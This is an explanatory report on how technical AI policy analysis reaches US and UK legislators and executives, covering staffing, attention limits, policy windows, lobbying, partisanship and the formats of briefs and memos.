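# How technical AI policy analysis reaches legislators and executives, and which formats shape their decisions

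## What technical AI policy analysis is and how it reaches a decision

Technical AI policy analysis uses evidence about AI systems to assess a risk or compare policy options. University researchers, think tanks, government institutes and AI companies produce it for decision-makers, the legislators, presidents, governors, ministers and agency heads who can vote on a law, sign an order or veto a bill. Few decision-makers read the research themselves. Staffers, who work for a legislator, a committee or an executive office, read and filter it for them and draft documents based on it.

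Technical AI policy analysis is part of a wider field that Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, call "technical AI governance", which also includes tools for enforcing rules. They start from the problem that officials often lack the information to tell whether they need to step in, or which measure would work if they did. For example, several governments took up the idea of watermarking AI-generated content with a hidden signal that software can detect, but Reuel and colleagues thought it unclear whether the available methods could do what those governments wanted.

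One kind of analysis is the capability test, in which testers give a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and count how often it succeeds. These tests matter most for frontier models, the models at or near the most capable level of their time, because nobody has much experience of what they can do. A US executive order of June 2026 asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

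A risk forecast estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and when. Reuel and colleagues outline one in which analysts track technical progress in video generation, use it to predict how serious deepfakes (convincing fake footage) will become, and judge whether the government needs to respond. Other forecasts concern superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. The term has spread from the research literature to the title of a presidential order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

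Analysts who compare regulatory options start with a goal and consider which rule would serve it best. They might compare requiring developers to register their models with an agency against only requiring them to disclose facts about the models, or checking compliance in advance against settling cases after something has gone wrong. Reuel and colleagues point out that the answer can depend on technical details. For instance, a rule that relies on outside auditors works better if they can evaluate a model reliably without seeing its inner workings.

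Such comparisons always contain value judgements. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores AI proposals on how strongly they emphasise five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They hold that value-neutral policy analysis is impossible, since somebody has to choose what to measure and how much weight it gets. Their remedy is to put those choices in the open. (The scores describe emphasis only, so a proposal can score high on safety and still fail to make anyone safer.)

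### From a test result to a legal duty

Suppose, for example, that researchers let a frontier model attack a simulated company network ten times, with the model's safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and it breaks in seven times. Their paper gives the method, the conditions and the uncertainty that comes with only ten attempts, but no advice to governments.

Next, an intermediary (a think tank, advocacy group, professional society or government research office) usually picks the findings that bear on a current policy question, combines them with other work and adds a recommendation. The invented result might become "AI models can break into company networks, and developers should have to test for this before release". The details most likely to be omitted are that the safeguards were switched off and that there were no defenders. Researchers sometimes take this step themselves,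 as Reuel and colleagues did when they attached a two-page policy brief to their long paper.

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced references among about two million US policy documents from 1998 to 2021. The policy documents that government bodies cited came most often from think tanks if they drew on scientific publications, and mostly from other government bodies if they contained no scientific references. House and Senate committees under Democratic control relied more on left-leaning think tanks, and those under Republican control on right-leaning ones, so a finding that reaches Congress through a single think tank may reach mainly one side. Citation data can't be used to tell whether a document changed anyone's mind.

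Official committees can play the same part, and the losses are easier to see there. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They compared the reports with a catalogue of AI risks from the academic literature. The reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks. They covered risks briefly, without specifics and one at a time, whereas researchers stress how technical and social causes combine. The comparison does not show whether the committees left the detail out or never received it.

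The analysis next goes to a staffer. For *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, Kirshenbaum (2025) interviewed 30 senior congressional staffers about where they turn for information. Nearly all described a ranking in which party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists come before universities, think tanks and nonprofits, and none would call a scientist first about a scientific question. This ranking and the citation data can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because think tanks may supply much of the written evidence while people closer to the office decide whether anyone uses it. The staffer adds the political setting, including the party's position, the district's interests and the fate of earlier bills. In the invented case, the decision-maker might read: "Bill requires tests before release. Chair supports, a large local employer opposes. Recommend yes, with an exemption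 for small firms." This note leaves out the seven break-ins and adds an exemption that has no basis in the test.

By the time the analysis reaches the decision-maker, it has been reduced to a choice. The decision-maker contributes authority and a judgement about whom to trust. Karen and Bret Bogenschneider, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reported on interviews with state legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin, who judged research less by its methods than by its source's reputation for being reliable and nonpartisan. The research also had to be credible to their opponents, because they would be negotiating with them. It influenced them more early on, in committee, and on new or technical subjects, but had little influence on moral questions or after personal tragedies.

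Drafting a law then raises questions that the research may never have answered. The attorneys who draft bills for the US House of Representatives list them in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026): to whom the policy applies, who carries it out, what happens to those who ignore it, when it starts and which existing laws it conflicts with. The choice of verb also matters, since "shall" creates a duty and "may" only gives permission. The Office considers a section of findings generally unnecessary, except where it helps to establish that Congress has the power to regulate the activity, so a law can omit the evidence that prompted it. In the invented example, somebody must now decide which models the law covers, which agency receives the results and what a developer must do after a bad one, because a count of seven break-ins in ten doesn't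 settle any of these questions.

### One vote or one signature

A member of Congress who agrees with an analysis cannot enact it alone. A bill must pass both houses and go to the president. It becomes law if the president signs it, if two-thirds of each house override a veto, or if ten days pass without presidential action while Congress is in session. The member has only one vote, and everyone else who affects the result has their own sources and commitments.

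Some legislators also influence how their colleagues vote, though. State legislators face hundreds of bills a session and cannot study them all. The Bogenschneiders describe how legislators therefore specialise, and ask the recognised expert on a subject how to vote. Those experts often earn and keep their reputation by using research in depth. An analyst who reaches the right specialist while the bill is still in committee may therefore influence many members who never see the analysis.

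An executive order needs only the president's signature, but many people help write it. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the usual process. Either the president asks for an order or an agency proposes one, and an official writes the first draft. The Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates the process, circulates the draft to other agencies, and they commonly argue over the wording through at least three drafts. Justice Department lawyers check that the order is legal. The president then receives it with a memo on the remaining disagreements, and seldom takes a direct part before that.

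Technical analysis can enter this process through the letter that the agency proposing an order must send, the rounds of comment, and the memo of disagreements. The formal rule, published by the Office of the Federal Register, requires the letter to explain the order's nature, purpose, background and effect. But the procedure is mostly custom, and Richards notes that presidents have issued significant orders without following it. An analyst who knows only the official channel would miss those decisions.

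An executive order is quicker to issue than a statute, but it needs a legal basis in the Constitution or in a power that Congress has delegated. It is also easier to undo, because a later president can generally revoke it. For example, Migineishvili and colleagues recount that President Biden issued an order on AI in 2023 and that the Trump administration began dismantling its policies after the 2024 election.

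### Four effects that people call influence

Claims that a piece of analysis "influenced policy" mix up four effects. Decision-makers may notice and remember the analysis. It may change how they understand a problem. It may change which option they choose. Or it may supply the wording of a law.

An issue often gets attention through a meme, a phrase, image or number that people repeat because it is easy to remember and pass on. A meme can spread through a legislature without its source or the conditions under which it was true. Narratives, which convey a policy problem through characters and events, also hold attention, and they can change how people understand the problem by showing who harms whom.

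Framing affects understanding more directly, by presenting an issue as a particular kind of problem. Carvão and colleagues describe how American politics frames AI as a winner-takes-all race for economic and geopolitical supremacy. Within that frame, a proposal for slower, better-tested releases can look like an unpatriotic handicap. The same proposal looks routine when it is framed as product safety, even though the facts about AI are the same.

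Analysis can also influence the wording of a law without influencing the decision to legislate, or the reverse. An office that has already decided to legislate may take a definition from outside experts because it is ready to use. An analysis can also convince a minister to act even if nothing from it appears in the text that government lawyers write.

The standard vocabulary for all this comes from Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how governments use social research from the 1970s on. The study protocol *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* credits Weiss with the original typology and later scholars, notably Pelz, with expanding it. Its three best-known categories are these:

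- Instrumental use: someone applies research directly to a decision, for example by adopting a test because a study showed that it works.
- Conceptual use: research changes how someone thinks about a problem, perhaps long before any decision.
- Symbolic use: someone cites research to justify a position they already hold.

Most researchers hope for instrumental use, but Weiss thought it was rare. AcaWiki's summary of Weiss's 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions that must all hold at once. There must be a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information, and people with the authority to make it. The research must fit their circumstances, give clear and well-supported findings, arrive while they are deciding, make sense to them and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss found that studies that did affect decisions directly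 usually affected narrow, low-level ones.

Conceptual use is probably much more common. Conaway takes from an earlier Weiss article the lesson that officials use research more to understand a problem than to choose a solution. Weiss considered this risky because the ideas that gradually enter official thinking may be oversimplified or wrong. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes Weiss's word for the result, "endarkenment".

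In the best data on Congress, offices use scientific information mostly symbolically, to support positions they have already taken. For *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) asked staffers, and scientists on one-year fellowships in congressional offices, how they used this information. According to Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, 73% of the staffers' use was symbolic and 19% was for forming new positions. The fellows' figures were 68% and 18%, so scientific training made almost no difference. The staffers worked on energy, natural resources and science, which include some of the most polarised subjects in Congress, so use may be less symbolic on other subjects. *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, an account of the same research in Issues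 in Science and Technology, suggests that evidence has more room to shape positions on new technologies that have not yet divided the parties. AI may be losing that advantage, if Carvão and colleagues are right that the debate quickly splits between removing barriers and putting safety first.

Symbolic use still matters because, as the National Research Council argues, a politician who cites evidence makes it harder for opponents to ignore evidence. The categories are also hard to tell apart in a real case, since officials often cannot say which kind of use they made of a study. Roughly, conceptual use matches a change in understanding and instrumental use a change in choice. Symbolic use is harder to place, because it can produce speeches, citations and even bill text without changing anyone's view.

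### Why influence is hard to prove

The effect of an analysis is hard to establish, mainly because nobody can observe what the same legislature would have done without it. Research is also only one cause among many, and its effects may take years. Asking people what research they used would miss some of its influence. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) notes that people can use research unknowingly, as when a school district adopts a curriculum without realising that studies support it.

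*Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 144 studies of how health research affected policy. Some started with a piece of research and traced its effects forward. This suits funders who want to account for their spending, but it makes it tempting to credit the research with changes that had other causes. Others started with a policy and traced its sources back, which gives a more realistic picture of the competing pressures but often cannot isolate what any particular study contributed. Newson and colleagues favour combining the two approaches.

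Most claims about formats for AI policy analysis rest on less than either method. The usual kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Evidence | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and downloads | Somebody opened the document | Who it was, and whether they read it |
| Stated interest | A decision-maker or staffer asked for more, or called the work useful | Whether they were being polite, and whether they did anything |
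| Public statements | A decision-maker repeated a finding or phrase on the record | Whether they already held the position |
| Bill text | A provision matches the recommendation | Whether it would have appeared anyway, and whether it will pass |
| Decisions compared with a control group | People who received the analysis decided differently from similar people who did not | Whether the result holds for other issues and places |

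Evidence ranks higher the closer its measured outcome is to a binding decision, and higher if it includes a comparison with people who did not receive the analysis. It can be strong on one criterion and weak on the other. A randomised experiment that measures only public statements provides little evidence about effects on law, but it is better evidence of cause than a matching phrase in a bill when nobody has traced where the phrase came from. UTHealth Houston's *Impact of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration Model* describes a mixed case, an evaluation of a program that connects researchers with congressional offices. The evaluators used random assignment, then surveyed staffers and reviewed legislators' public statements and the bills they introduced. This design can show whether the program changed what offices said and proposed, but an introduced bill must still pass both houses and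 go to the president before it can become law.

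## How decision-makers' time is limited, and who gets it

An analysis can't influence anyone until a few busy people spend time on it. The average US House member's office has about 15 staffers, eight in Washington and seven in the member's home district (Petersen 2023, *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*). District staff mostly help constituents, so nearly half the office probably has little to do with policy, though location is only a rough guide because some Washington staffers answer constituents' mail. The law lets each member employ up to 18 permanent staffers and four part-time or temporary ones. The average office is below that limit, probably because the money runs out first.

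Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that legislative staff, who follow bills and advise on votes, make up about 21% of the House workforce. That is three or four people per office to cover every subject Congress deals with. Interns and other temporary staff make up another 19%, while the number of permanent junior posts fell from 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Awan founded the company that compiles these data from House spending records. Only 13% of interns since 2009 have stayed or come back, so anyone who explains AI testing to a junior staffer in spring may have to explain it again to a replacement in autumn.

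Senators have more staff. Brookings' *Congressional Staff and Operating Expenses* (2019) lists 3,917 personal staff for the Senate in 2015, or about 39 per senator, and puts 43% of personal staff in home-state offices. According to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, British MPs have far fewer, typically three to five, many of whom mainly do constituency work. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. These are estimates rather than payroll figures, from someone who briefed parliamentarians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI.

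Some American state legislators have no full-time staff. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), South Dakota state senator Amber Hulse describes using AI for policy research, constituents' email, speeches and writing legislation.

### What fills the day

Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, testified that constituents call Congress more than 81 million times a year, or about 150,000 times for each voting member (printed in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026). *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* gives an estimate of 65,000 emails per House office in 2020, or about 250 every working day. In the 1970s, the average office received about 12,500 communications of all kinds a year. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*,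 estimates that about one eligible citizen in seven contacts their representative in a given year, and says this is already enough to overwhelm staff regularly.

Offices also do casework, which means helping individuals who can't get an answer from a federal agency about a pension, a passport or a visa. Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says* (2026) describes an informal 2024 survey in which House offices reported averages of 10 to 51 new cases a week, and Senate offices 40 to 325. A political crisis can also overwhelm offices with calls. According to Roll Call, Senator Lisa Murkowski told constituents that the Senate was getting 1,600 calls a minute early in 2025, up from the usual 40. Senate voicemail boxes fill up at about 1,000 messages, according to PBS News, so a researcher who called an office then might not have been able to leave a message.

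Members of Congress work about 70 hours a week when Congress is in session and close to 60 when it isn't, according to older Congressional Management Foundation research cited by The Fulcrum. Even so, only 6% of senior staff in another of the foundation's surveys were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand and consider policy, according to the Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis*.

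Suppose, for illustration, that a staffer has 20 hours a week for policy and divides them equally among 20 issues, one of which is AI. At two minutes a page, a 300-page report would take ten hours to read. That is all the staffer's AI time for ten weeks, with none left for meetings or other reading on the subject. A two-page summary would take four minutes. In practice, staffers don't divide their time equally. Most issues get no time in most weeks so that one or two can get a whole afternoon, which makes the timing of a report matter even more than it would under an equal split.

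The number of bills is growing as well. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills between 2019 and 2022, according to figures in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). In 2025 alone, all 50 states considered AI legislation and 38 adopted around 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The 78 attorneys who draft bills for the House received 23,239 requests on all subjects in the first 13 months of the current Congress, or about 300 each, as reported in The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. In the previous Congress they prepared 30,494 bills, of which members introduced about a third.

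### How people choose what to read

*The Politics of Attention* (2005), by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, is the standard account of how overload affects governments. It argues that the top of a government is roughly like a person, who can concentrate on only one or two things at a time. Legislatures get around this by giving subjects to committees, which can work on many issues at once. But an issue that needs party leaders, a president or a floor vote has to wait its turn. Jones and Baumgartner conclude that governments underreact to a steady flow of evidence for years, then overreact when an issue finally gets their attention. US budgets fit this pattern. Most annual changes in spending were tiny and a few were enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would give. But vetoes and voting rules could produce much the same pattern, so the budgets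 can't show how much of it comes from limited attention.

If they are right, the tenth sound report on an AI risk may have no visible effect, while a much weaker document may get attention a month later because decision-makers have turned to the issue. The reception of either document is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

Stefaan Walgrave and Yves Dejaeghere interviewed a small group of leading Belgian politicians for *Surviving Information Overload* (2017). The politicians coped with the volume of information partly by having capable assistants filter out most of it before it reached them, and partly by using simple rules of thumb about what deserved attention. Ministers and party leaders have much better support than ordinary legislators, so an MP with three staffers probably relies more on the rules of thumb.

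One such rule is to judge a document by who sent it. The congressional staffers who ranked party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists above universities were deciding what to read as well as what to believe. Another is to follow the party's known position, which lets a legislator vote without reading anything. Jacobson and colleagues argue that legislators were unusually free to listen to outsiders in AI's first years as a legislative subject, because the parties had no established positions on it.

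Legislators also look for a connection to their constituents. Casework can supply one, since caseworkers hear about a failure when people start asking for help. According to Roll Call, caseworkers documented patterns of misconduct at veterans' health facilities in Phoenix in 2014 and picked up early signs of the 2022 infant formula shortage, which later became the subject of congressional hearings. An AI system that wrongly cuts off benefits would also show up in casework, but anyone presenting a forecast about models that don't exist yet needs another way to make it relevant to a district. ControlAI uses opinion polls and press cuttings for this because, in García Martínez's experience, parliamentarians engage more readily with a subject when they can see that their constituents care about it.

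Chance also affects who gets a meeting. García Martínez attributes success largely to being at the top of an inbox at the right moment, and advises people to keep writing after one or two unanswered emails. An office that doesn't reply may simply not have read the message.

### Policy windows

Some moments are much better than others for reaching decision-makers. A policy window is a short period when events and politics make action on an issue possible. The idea comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently. People in government become aware of problems through a disaster, a statistic or a run of complaints. Specialists develop solutions and argue about them, often for years and often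 without a particular problem in mind. Politics changes as elections bring in new officials or the public mood shifts.

A window opens when a problem or political change makes leaders want to act. Somebody then has to connect a solution to that problem or change before leaders turn to something else. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They spend most of their time circulating an idea, getting specialists used to it and answering objections, so that it already seems familiar when the window opens.

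A group that starts writing its proposal after an AI accident will therefore probably finish too late. Some opportunities are predictable. Laws with expiry dates come up for renewal, and Congress passes a defence bill every year. Members filed hundreds of amendments to that bill in the summer of 2026. An analyst can plan for these dates, and a modest proposal that fits an existing bill may have better prospects than an ambitious one that needs its own bill.

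Kingdon's theory explains past laws better than it predicts new ones. After a law passes, anyone can say that a policy window was open, and advocates have an incentive to say that one is open now.

### Who reads for the decision-maker

Committee staff usually know a subject better than a member's personal staff do, and they often write the bill. House committees had 1,170 staffers in 2023, 38% fewer than in 1977, and most of the drop came in 1995. In the Brookings figures, the staff of the House committee responsible for science fell from 86 to 48 that year and was 45 in 2015. Petersen suggests that the House may have shifted from collective committee work, such as legislation and oversight, towards members' individual work, such as constituent service.

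Congress also cut its own research agencies. In 1995 it abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, whose 143 employees had studied new technologies for both chambers. The Congressional Research Service calls itself Congress's nonpartisan think tank in *CRS Services to District and State Offices* (2026). It still serves every office, but its staff shrank from 847 in 1979 to 609 in 2015. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, lost more than 2,000 posts over the same period. The UK Parliament has a research library in each House and a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which prepares briefings for members of both. When one of these bodies cites outside analysts in a nonpartisan briefing, their work can reach offices that ignore emails from advocacy groups.

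Hiring more staff wouldn't necessarily mean more reading. Research on legislators' requests to federal agencies, as described by the University of Michigan's Ford School, found that extra capacity supports more constituent service. That capacity probably comes from the additional staff that committee chairs get. The researchers didn't measure whether those offices also learned more about policy.

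In the executive branch, much of the technical reading and testing is done by government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the person an analyst most needs to reach may not work at either, and may change within months. In June 2026, Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center* listed the Commerce secretary, the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and a National Economic Council official among the people then shaping AI policy. Two of the administration's main AI advisers had left or were about to leave, as was a senior policy adviser to the national cyber director. Amazon dealt with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, when it raised safety concerns about the AI company Anthropic, and one of Axios's sources said companies and infrastructure operators trusted him. The Treasury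 doesn't oversee AI testing, so a less well-connected analyst relying on an organisation chart would have contacted someone else.

Staffers now use chatbots for some of their reading as well. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that staffers were using chatbots to sort constituents' mail and draft amendments, and that one subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. Most staffers said they didn't know the rules, and some had seen chatbots invent bills. House guidance forbids finalising legislation with AI, but that ban doesn't cover summaries of policy reports. If a staffer asks a chatbot what a report on AI risk says, the chatbot's summary determines which findings and caveats the staffer sees, and the company that made the chatbot may be one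 that the report proposes to regulate. Nobody seems to know yet whether this makes the summaries worse than those written by junior staffers.

### Fellows and the people who fund them

Fellowship programmes offer an overloaded office a technically trained person whose salary it pays only in part or not at all. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know about AI and other emerging technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow can explain what a test result means, find the right outside expert and notice when a draft definition makes no technical sense. But fellows also adapt to the offices they join. In a survey by Akerlof and colleagues, scientists on fellowships used science to support existing positions about as often as ordinary staffers did.

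Horizon is criticized mainly for its funding. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Critics quoted there argued that the fellows drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias, and towards speculative ones, and that the licensing rules popular in this network would protect the leading AI companies from competition. Horizon replies that its funders choose neither the fellows nor their placements, and that fellows take their instructions from their host office. Defenders also complain that reporters treat corporate lobbying as normal and philanthropic money as sinister.

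Horizon's reply answers the charge that a donor directs what fellows do, but it doesn't fully answer the charge about the agenda. A donor who pays for AI fellows and not housing fellows gives Congress more capacity on AI, whatever the fellows believe. Whether that is a distortion depends on who would otherwise provide that capacity, which in an office with three or four legislative staff would often be a lobbyist.

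### Lobbyists and campaign money

Companies have the money to lobby repeatedly. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in US politics, counted 648 companies that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. In Britain, several of the parliamentarians and staffers whom García Martínez met said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. They may have said this out of politeness, since García Martínez had come to talk about the risks, but their remarks are consistent with the US figures.

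In 2024, Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described what such a campaign can do. IBM and Meta led a loose coalition that included the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. It presented AI as a business opportunity more than a danger, and argued that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, said that colleagues had become more realistic about the risks and called licensing of frontier models the wrong path. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI and may well have thought so anyway. Ted Lieu, the task force's Democratic co-chair, had called himself "freaked out" by such models a year earlier, but by 2024 he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on them and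 wanted to know exactly what threat or harm a law would stop. The lobbying may have contributed to this change, but a good analyst should also have been able to answer Lieu's question.

Established industries lobby better than new ones, and they don't always oppose regulation. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law regulating the software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped to draft and amend the bill. Its members lose business when courts release more people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want scrutiny of the software. By contrast, Colorado's 2022 bill on facial recognition passed with only two witnesses opposing it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, which was founded in 2017 and had little lobbying experience. Jacobson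 and colleagues, who studied both cases, warn that AI developers have since become better organised.

Campaign money can affect even legislators who have never met the donor. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to spend on the 2026 elections. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's bill on frontier model safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Any legislator considering an AI bill could see that sponsoring it might attract campaign spending for or against them. Analysts can't offer anything comparable, but a legislator who has already decided to take the risk will need good evidence to defend the decision.

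### How AI becomes a party issue

Democrats and Republicans differ in how often they cite research. In *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (2025), Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang compared citations in congressional committee documents and think tank reports. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific work as those from Republican-controlled committees, and left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones. The two sides also cited different science, and only about 5 or 6% of the papers were cited by both. Citing research doesn't always mean using it, but a technical paper that relies only on its journal's reputation will probably do better with Democrats than with Republicans.

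For AI in particular, the best evidence on legislators comes from the states. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans were overrepresented, those who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and the answers predate ChatGPT.

At that time the parties agreed on much. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about methods. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise in AI. They also disagreed about uses of AI such as policing, where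 51% of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

Respondents also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. But when asked only about ethical and social implications, both parties ranked academics second on average. Researchers who stick to a specific question seem to get both parties to listen more easily than those who offer views on AI policy in general.

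Jacobson and colleagues use these answers and four state laws to identify four things that can make an AI bill partisan: how its supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it seems to belong to. Illinois shows the effect of the policy tool. In 2019 its legislature passed a bipartisan law that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later an amendment required some of these employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small bloc of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

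Support from academics may have helped a Colorado bill on facial recognition win Republican votes. When the state considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. The next year, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, which attracted more Republican votes even though it was the stricter kind of regulation. But the second bill mostly restricted public bodies instead of private businesses, and it covered schools as well as the police, so the comparison can't isolate the academics' effect. All four cases are also laws that passed, so bills killed by partisanship are missing.

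In Idaho, supporters redefined the problem while the bill was in committee. They first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents called speculative. The Republican sponsor then shifted to transparency, saying that people at least needed to see inside the "black box". Legislators who had opposed the bill became interested when a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's own use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions. The bill passed unanimously, but only after its supporters removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias.

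## Written briefs, memos and summaries

Analysis usually reaches an office first as a short document. Four common formats are the policy brief, the one-page handout that visitors leave after a meeting, the decision memo and the daily intelligence brief. They differ in what they put first and what they leave out. Following one finding through all four shows these differences. The example here is again the invented test, which had seven break-ins in ten attempts on an undefended company network.

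### One finding in four formats

A policy brief is a document of a few pages that summarises evidence and recommends or compares actions. It has to make sense to someone who has never met the author. Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) point out in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* that guides to writing briefs disagree about whether authors should include their own opinion. A brief roughly reverses the order of a scientific paper. The conclusion comes first, often in the title ("Test AI models for hacking skills before release"), followed by why the problem matters now, some evidence and the options. The methods shrink to a sentence or a link, but a short, striking figure such as "seven out of ten" would probably stay in.

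The one-page handout works mainly as a reminder. On Think Tanks' *Should think tanks write policy briefs?* describes how a document handed over during a meeting can help people recall the discussion and make the visitor more credible. A handout typically opens with a request, such as sponsoring a particular bill, and adds a few facts, a local connection and a phone number. It leaves out nearly all the evidence because the visitor has just explained it in person. This works well for a staffer who was at the meeting, but not for a colleague who gets the page later without having heard the explanation.

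A decision memo is an internal document, so the researcher almost never writes it. It starts with the choice the official has to make and the deadline, then gives a recommendation, the options, their costs and who supports each one. Action memos to the US secretary of state include lines for marking each recommendation "approve" or "disapprove". The writer can leave out anything that doesn't help the official choose between the options. If every option involves testing models before release, the seven break-ins don't affect the choice, and the memo will cover which agency runs the tests and whether small firms are exempt.

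Whoever writes the memo has a lot of power over the result because they choose which options to list. Henry Kissinger joked in *White House Years* (1979) about officials who offer a choice of nuclear war, present policy and surrender, leaving only the middle one possible. A memo on AI policy might similarly offer a ban on all frontier models, no rules at all and the writer's own bill. An outside analyst can't prevent this, but can make another serious option easier to include by supplying its cost, legal basis and the name of an agency that could carry it out.

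Intelligence agencies write daily briefs for presidents and a few other senior officials. Each item is short and opens with a judgement. US analytic standards define words such as "likely" (a chance of 55 to 80%). Under these standards, analysts should explain how confident they are and may not argue for a policy. An item on the invented test might begin: "The model can probably break into undefended company networks. Our confidence is moderate because testers made only ten attempts." This format keeps more of the uncertainty than the others, but it doesn't give the reader a proposal to approve or reject.

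A brief's lack of options for action can be a serious weakness. On 6 August 2001, President George W. Bush received an intelligence item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Bush later told the 9/11 Commission that the item was historical in nature, and remembered being heartened that 70 investigations were under way. A decision memo on the same evidence would at least have had to list actions the president could order. Intelligence analysts are not allowed to propose such actions, so someone else would have had to write the memo.

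### Opened, repeated or believed

The best experiments on written formats come from public health and international development, and they measure very different outcomes. The easiest outcome to record is engagement with an email. *Cutting through the noise during crisis by enhancing the relevance of research* (2022) covers four randomised trials in which researchers emailed fact sheets to US state legislators, their staffers and federal staffers. The fact sheets were about COVID-19 (3,403 people), exploitation (6,846), police violence (3,488) and domestic violence (3,888). Some recipients got a subject line containing the legislator's name or district. In *Increasing the reach of science using tailored and targeted messages*, their own account of the research, Scott and Pugel (2022) write that this increased engagement in three of the four trials.

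The researchers also looked at which legislators engaged, though this analysis wasn't experimental. Committee membership was the best predictor of engagement. Members of judiciary committees, for example, engaged more with emails about policing. How common a problem was in the legislator's own state made little or no difference, which casts doubt on the standard advice to lead with local statistics. Legislators who often mentioned policing in public were more likely to engage with the policing email, but those who often mentioned COVID-19 were less likely to engage with the COVID-19 one. Scott and Pugel suspect that some legislators already had other sources of information.

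All four trials measured only what happened to the email, such as whether anyone opened it or clicked on a link. Some mail software opens messages automatically, so a recorded open doesn't guarantee that anyone read the message. Scott and Pugel regard email as a way to start a relationship, not as a strategy in its own right. Other email trials have varied the content by adding a story or, in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022), economic and local figures.

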